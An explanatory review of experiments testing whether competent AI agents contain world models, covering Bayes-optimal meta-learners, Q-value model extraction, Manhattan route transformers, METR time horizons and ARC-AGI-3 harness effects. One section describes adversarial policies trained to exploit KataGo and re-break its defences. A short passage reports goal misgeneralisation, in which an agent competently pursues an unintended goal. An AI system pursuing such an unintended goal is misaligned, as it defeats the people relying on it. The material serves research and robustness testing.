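Older work tested neural networks that were given no model. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argued that training a network with memory on many related tasks leads to near-optimal learning. They also argued that the network's memory tracks the statistics an ideal learner would use.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested both claims on 14 kinds of task. Ten involved prediction, such as predicting the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. Each episode had 20 steps and began with a new coin or pair of options, drawn from a fixed prior.

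Mikulik and colleagues measured success against the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior, and chose tasks for which this policy can be computed. For a coin, the policy depends only on the numbers of heads and tails so far. If all biases are equally likely at first, the best estimate of the probability of heads after two heads and a tail is 3/5.

Mikulik and colleagues compared the trained networks with the Bayes-optimal policy over 500 episodes for each of ten training runs per task, and found their behaviour almost indistinguishable. By the 3/N rule, 500 episodes could miss a kind of coin or bandit that makes up less than about 0.6% of the prior, so the result supports a premise about average performance but not about worst-case performance.

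Mikulik and colleagues compared structures by testing whether each system could simulate the other. One system simulates another if a single mapping matches every state of the second to a state of the first, so that from matched states both systems give the same outputs and move to matched states. They trained a small extra network to find the best mapping in each direction.

The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, so a network's memory contained what the ideal learner would have stored. The reverse simulation was less accurate on some tasks. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks remember more than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but a network may store them differently. Wentworth's theorem excludes this extra information by requiring the memory to hold as little as possible, but the networks' training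 did not impose that requirement.

On the bandit tasks, a second network could already predict the Bayes-optimal agent's state fairly well from an untrained network's memory. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network ends up in a different memory state for almost every history, which lets the second network calculate the counts. Finding the counts in a trained network's memory is therefore not enough to show that training put them there. The match between the outputs after translation is stronger evidence.

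*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) uses the same simulation test to compare networks trained only for reward with networks that also learn to predict. On a two-armed bandit, the predictive networks came closer to the Bayes-optimal states. The training method, as well as the task, can therefore affect how closely a network's memory resembles an ideal learner's.

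### Extracting a model from Q-values

These networks had to infer which task they faced, and the tests were about what they remembered of it. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* instead tests for transition probabilities in networks trained by a form of Q-learning, which doesn't build a transition model.

The method, P-learning, uses the fact that a Q-value is an average over possible next states. Suppose a network is pursuing some goal on the two-button machine. It values a running machine at the next step at 10 and a stopped one at 8, and it values pressing green on a stopped machine at 8.6. If green restarts the machine with probability P, then

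10P + 8(1 − P) = 8.6,

so P is 0.3. If the machine could also jam, there would be two unknown probabilities, and the observer would need the values for a second goal as well. P-learning searches for the transition probabilities that best fit all the equations at once.

The smallest environment was a grid of 68 cells divided into four rooms. The researchers trained networks to reach various cells, extracted a transition model from their Q-values, and used it to plan for two new goals. The table compares the resulting plans with the optimum.

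| Movement | Training goals | Return on the new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Turned 90 degrees half the time | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The theory guarantees success in the teleporting version only with 68 goals, so 20 was better than expected. The researchers made the observer's task easier in the other two versions. In the first, they added random noise to the rewards, because otherwise two cells at the same distance from the goal could have the same value, and the observer couldn't tell which one an action led to. In the second, they limited the search to models in which the agent stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell.

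They also trained networks to control a simulated arm with two joints, using only four target positions for its fingertip. The Q-values were quite inaccurate, but the extracted model was very close to the true dynamics. A small error alone would be weak evidence, because the extraction starts from a model in which almost nothing moves, which can already be nearly right over a single short step. Planning is a harder test, and policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal at reaching a distant position, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular velocity, although the original training rewarded only fingertip positions.

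The researchers repeated the arm experiment with 42 network sizes. The networks that earned more reward also contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. This fits the idea that competence requires a world model, but a larger network might improve both performance and Q-values without either causing the other.

Unlike the planner of Richens and colleagues, these networks had no built-in transition model, so the results are better evidence that training can produce information about transitions. But P-learning needs the network's Q-values and rewards, while the theorem about many goals needs only the agent's actions. The networks were also trained on single-target goals and never had to choose between bets.

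Richens and colleagues suggest a closer test. Other researchers have trained networks to follow new instructions in linear temporal logic, the formal language that the theorem uses for goals such as "eventually reach this state". An observer could give such a network the probe goals and record its first actions. If the observer could work out the transition probabilities from those actions, the network would have learned them well enough to act on them, even though no one gave it a model.

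## Tests on game-playing systems and large language models

Nobody can calculate the best achievable success rate for a game of Go or a software project. As before, a policy that succeeds with probability s has a failure rate of at most 1 − s. If a better policy succeeds with probability s′, the first policy's failure rate is at least 1 − s/s′. For example, a program that wins 60% of its games against an opponent that another player beats 90% of the time has a failure rate between 0.33 and 0.4.

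### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

An opponent with a fixed way of playing can count as part of the environment, so for a Go program the environment class is the set of possible opponents. Go programs are superhuman on average over ordinary opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested the worst case for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and it picks each move by searching possible continuations, guided by a neural network. It plays better with more search, which is measured in visits per move.

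Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. It began with random weights and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained another adversary. This one led KataGo to leave a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, where they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of games at 10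 million visits, though without the rule about passing.

KataGo's losses to this adversary involve regret because a player could have done better against it. The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, whereas a loss to a very strong opponent might involve no regret. If a good player can beat the adversary nine times in ten, KataGo's failure rate against it is at least 0.95 at 4,096 visits and at least 0.69 at 10 million. KataGo therefore doesn't meet a premise that requires a small failure rate in the worst case, however well it plays on average.

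KataGo has a search procedure that simulates future moves, so these losses don't show that it lacks a model or a planner. It contains much of what agent-structure conjectures predict, but it doesn't meet their premise that the agent robustly achieves its goals. The same is true of the planner that Richens and colleagues tested in a 20-state environment.

Repairing the known failures did not produce a program that meets the premise. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

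- KataGo's developer had added hand-made positions with ring-shaped groups to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but further training against the new program raised that adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat all the adversaries it had trained against in well over 90% of games with enough search. A newly trained adversary then won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's training computation. The adversary from the ninth round won 42% at 65,536 visits.
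- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. The new program also lost to attacks with ring-shaped groups.

A program's record against known adversaries is therefore little evidence of how it will do against a new one. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring, which amateurs easily learn to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they share.

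They also propose a standard between average and worst case, which measures how much computation it takes to train an adversary that wins reliably. An evaluator can test a system against this standard by using a stated amount of computation to attack it. None of the structural theorems discussed so far assumes this standard, and it would be hard to use in one because it depends on how good the available attack methods are.

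### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested what happens when conditions change during a task. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, on routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each linking two intersections in one direction. A route consists of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

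The first model found the shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs, so it was close to optimal on average at goals of the form "reach this intersection". Vafa and colleagues then added detours by replacing some of each model's turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. The table shows the share of routes that stayed on real streets and reached the destination.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
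|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest routes used in training have about 40 entries on average. If 1% of turns are detours, about a third of routes of that length contain at least one. About a third of the first model's routes failed too, which suggests that it hardly ever recovered from a detour.

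After a detour, the taxi is at an intersection from which the model could have begun a good route, and only the history is different. Vafa and colleagues tested whether that difference matters by taking two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checking whether the model accepted the same continuations after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The map they drew from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the real map.

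Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also read which intersection came next for 89% of legal moves at held-out intersections. The network uses this information. When they edited its activity to represent a different intersection beside the destination, its next move was correct for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

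The model's mistakes came mostly from errors in tracking its position. Its representations of different intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one weakens when the route is long and the destination is far away. The representation of a wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. Vafa and colleagues had tried to rule out simple slips by adding random errors to true routes at the model's error rate, which gave a much better map, but the model's errors aren't random in this way. In Beckmann and colleagues' tests, strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the model's success under 75% detours from 63% to 72%, so position errors explain only part of the failures.

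The two models trained on shortest routes had much weaker maps. Using the same test, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of intersections and 24% of street connections in one model, and 17% and 12% in the other. Vafa and colleagues had earlier read the current intersection correctly more than 90% of the time in both models, but they used a different method and averaged over positions on routes instead of counting intersections. Even so, the model that produced the best routes had a far worse map than the model whose routes wandered.

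This result is consistent with what a premise about average performance can guarantee. An observer could find a street by asking the model for a route between its two ends and checking whether the answer is a single turn. But a street joins only about one pair of intersections in 2,100, so a model could be right about 97% of all pairs and still be wrong about every pair joined by a street.

The random-walk model's map is evidence of internal structure, but not of planning. The network chooses among legal turns using a representation of the direction to the destination. Removing this representation left the turns legal but severely reduced the model's ability to reach distant destinations. None of the mechanisms Beckmann and colleagues describe compares whole routes.

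### New tasks and unintended goals

A follow-up by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changed the task instead of the conditions. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A program that searched for formulas to fit these force predictions found a different law for each of five sets of solar systems, and none was Newton's.

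Part of this test required information that isn't needed to predict orbits. The force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit hardly depends on that mass, so a system could predict orbits perfectly without having learned it. This can't fully explain why the five formulas were wrong, because orbits do depend on how gravity weakens with distance, and none of the formulas contained the inverse-square law.

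In a clearer example from the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and then to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The networks had kept the distinctions that their original task rewarded and lost others, as one would expect from Wentworth's theorem about memory.

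A policy can also do badly in new conditions because of goal misgeneralisation, as the corner-seeking mouse did. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defined this failure formally and demonstrated it in agents trained on Procgen, a set of automatically generated games designed to produce robust generalisation. The agents failed on slightly modified versions of the games. More varied training reduced the problem, and regret-based training later did the same in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mouse experiments.

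The score for the intended goal doesn't distinguish this failure from incompetence. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret at finding cheese but may have none at reaching the corner. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the environment can make such a policy worse at the intended goal, because the policy then plans more competently for the wrong one. This doesn't affect theorems that derive internal structure from success, but an evaluator can't infer from failure at one goal that the structure is missing.

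### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises the success rates of language-model agents as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people first complete most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

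On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. If the success rate is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, extrapolating from these two figures gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

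The 50% figure is an average over tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 therefore doesn't meet a premise that requires success half the time on every two-hour task. The label "always failed" is also uncertain for a single task, because METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent that succeeds 39% of the time has a 5% chance of failing all six.

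A 50% success rate shows only that the average failure rate is at most one half, and at that level a randomised policy need not reveal anything about its environment. An 80% success rate is more promising, but it is still an average, and Cifuentes's theorem requires the bound on failure to hold for every goal. METR's tasks also don't set many goals in one environment, because each task is largely its own environment.

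According to the page, horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives two second-hand figures from a report in The Information: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles every 3.6 months.

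The update also shows how much an average depends on the choice of tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR staff judged none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and that horizons on OpenAI's own internal work are much shorter and have grown more slowly. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. A success rate on automatically marked tasks therefore may not hold for other tasks.

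### ARC-AGI-3 and what counts as the policy

Unlike METR's agents, an agent in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, receives no instructions. It enters an unfamiliar turn-based game and has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. The benchmark tests the "must learn" part of the premise, and the agent has to learn within a single game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores for the same model, published on the same day in September 2026 but obtained with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model and actions back to the game, and it controls how much of the past the model can use. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

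| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* also reported a similar improvement for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with that model's 30.16% on the leaderboard. At the end of October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the same two headline figures for Astra.

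A policy maps the history of observations to an action, so the policy being tested is the network together with its harness. Astra's network is part of two policies, and neither score measures the network alone. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because they all use it. But if a theorem's premise holds only for the network with the adapter, its conclusion applies only to that combination. The information about a game could then be in the preserved reasoning rather than in the network's weights.

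The Standard harness resembles the set-up of Wentworth's theorem, in which all earlier information must pass through a limited memory. If the notes are the only record of earlier turns that reaches the model, anything it learned in those turns and uses later must be in them. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules of the game and unfinished plans in shorthand. Researchers could check which entries affect its play by changing them and watching the next moves, much as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's position.

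A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. These programs are separate components with visible inputs and outputs, which is close to what Wentworth asks for. But the evidence for them comes from reading the files, not from the score. Astra also did well in the adapter without writing such programs, so high performance alone doesn't establish that a policy contains them.

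Human baselines are only a loose check on regret. With maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The median player isn't optimal, so using fewer actions doesn't show that Astra's regret is small.

A nearly perfect score also doesn't establish a regret bound for unfamiliar environments in general. If a policy solved all 100 games drawn at random from a fixed generator, the 3/N rule would put its average probability of failure on games from that generator below about 3%. But ARC-AGI-3 has no such generator. ARC Prize chose games that people can solve, all with deterministic rules and fixed goals. Extending the result to environments with chance events or open-ended goals would require a separate argument that success carries over to them.
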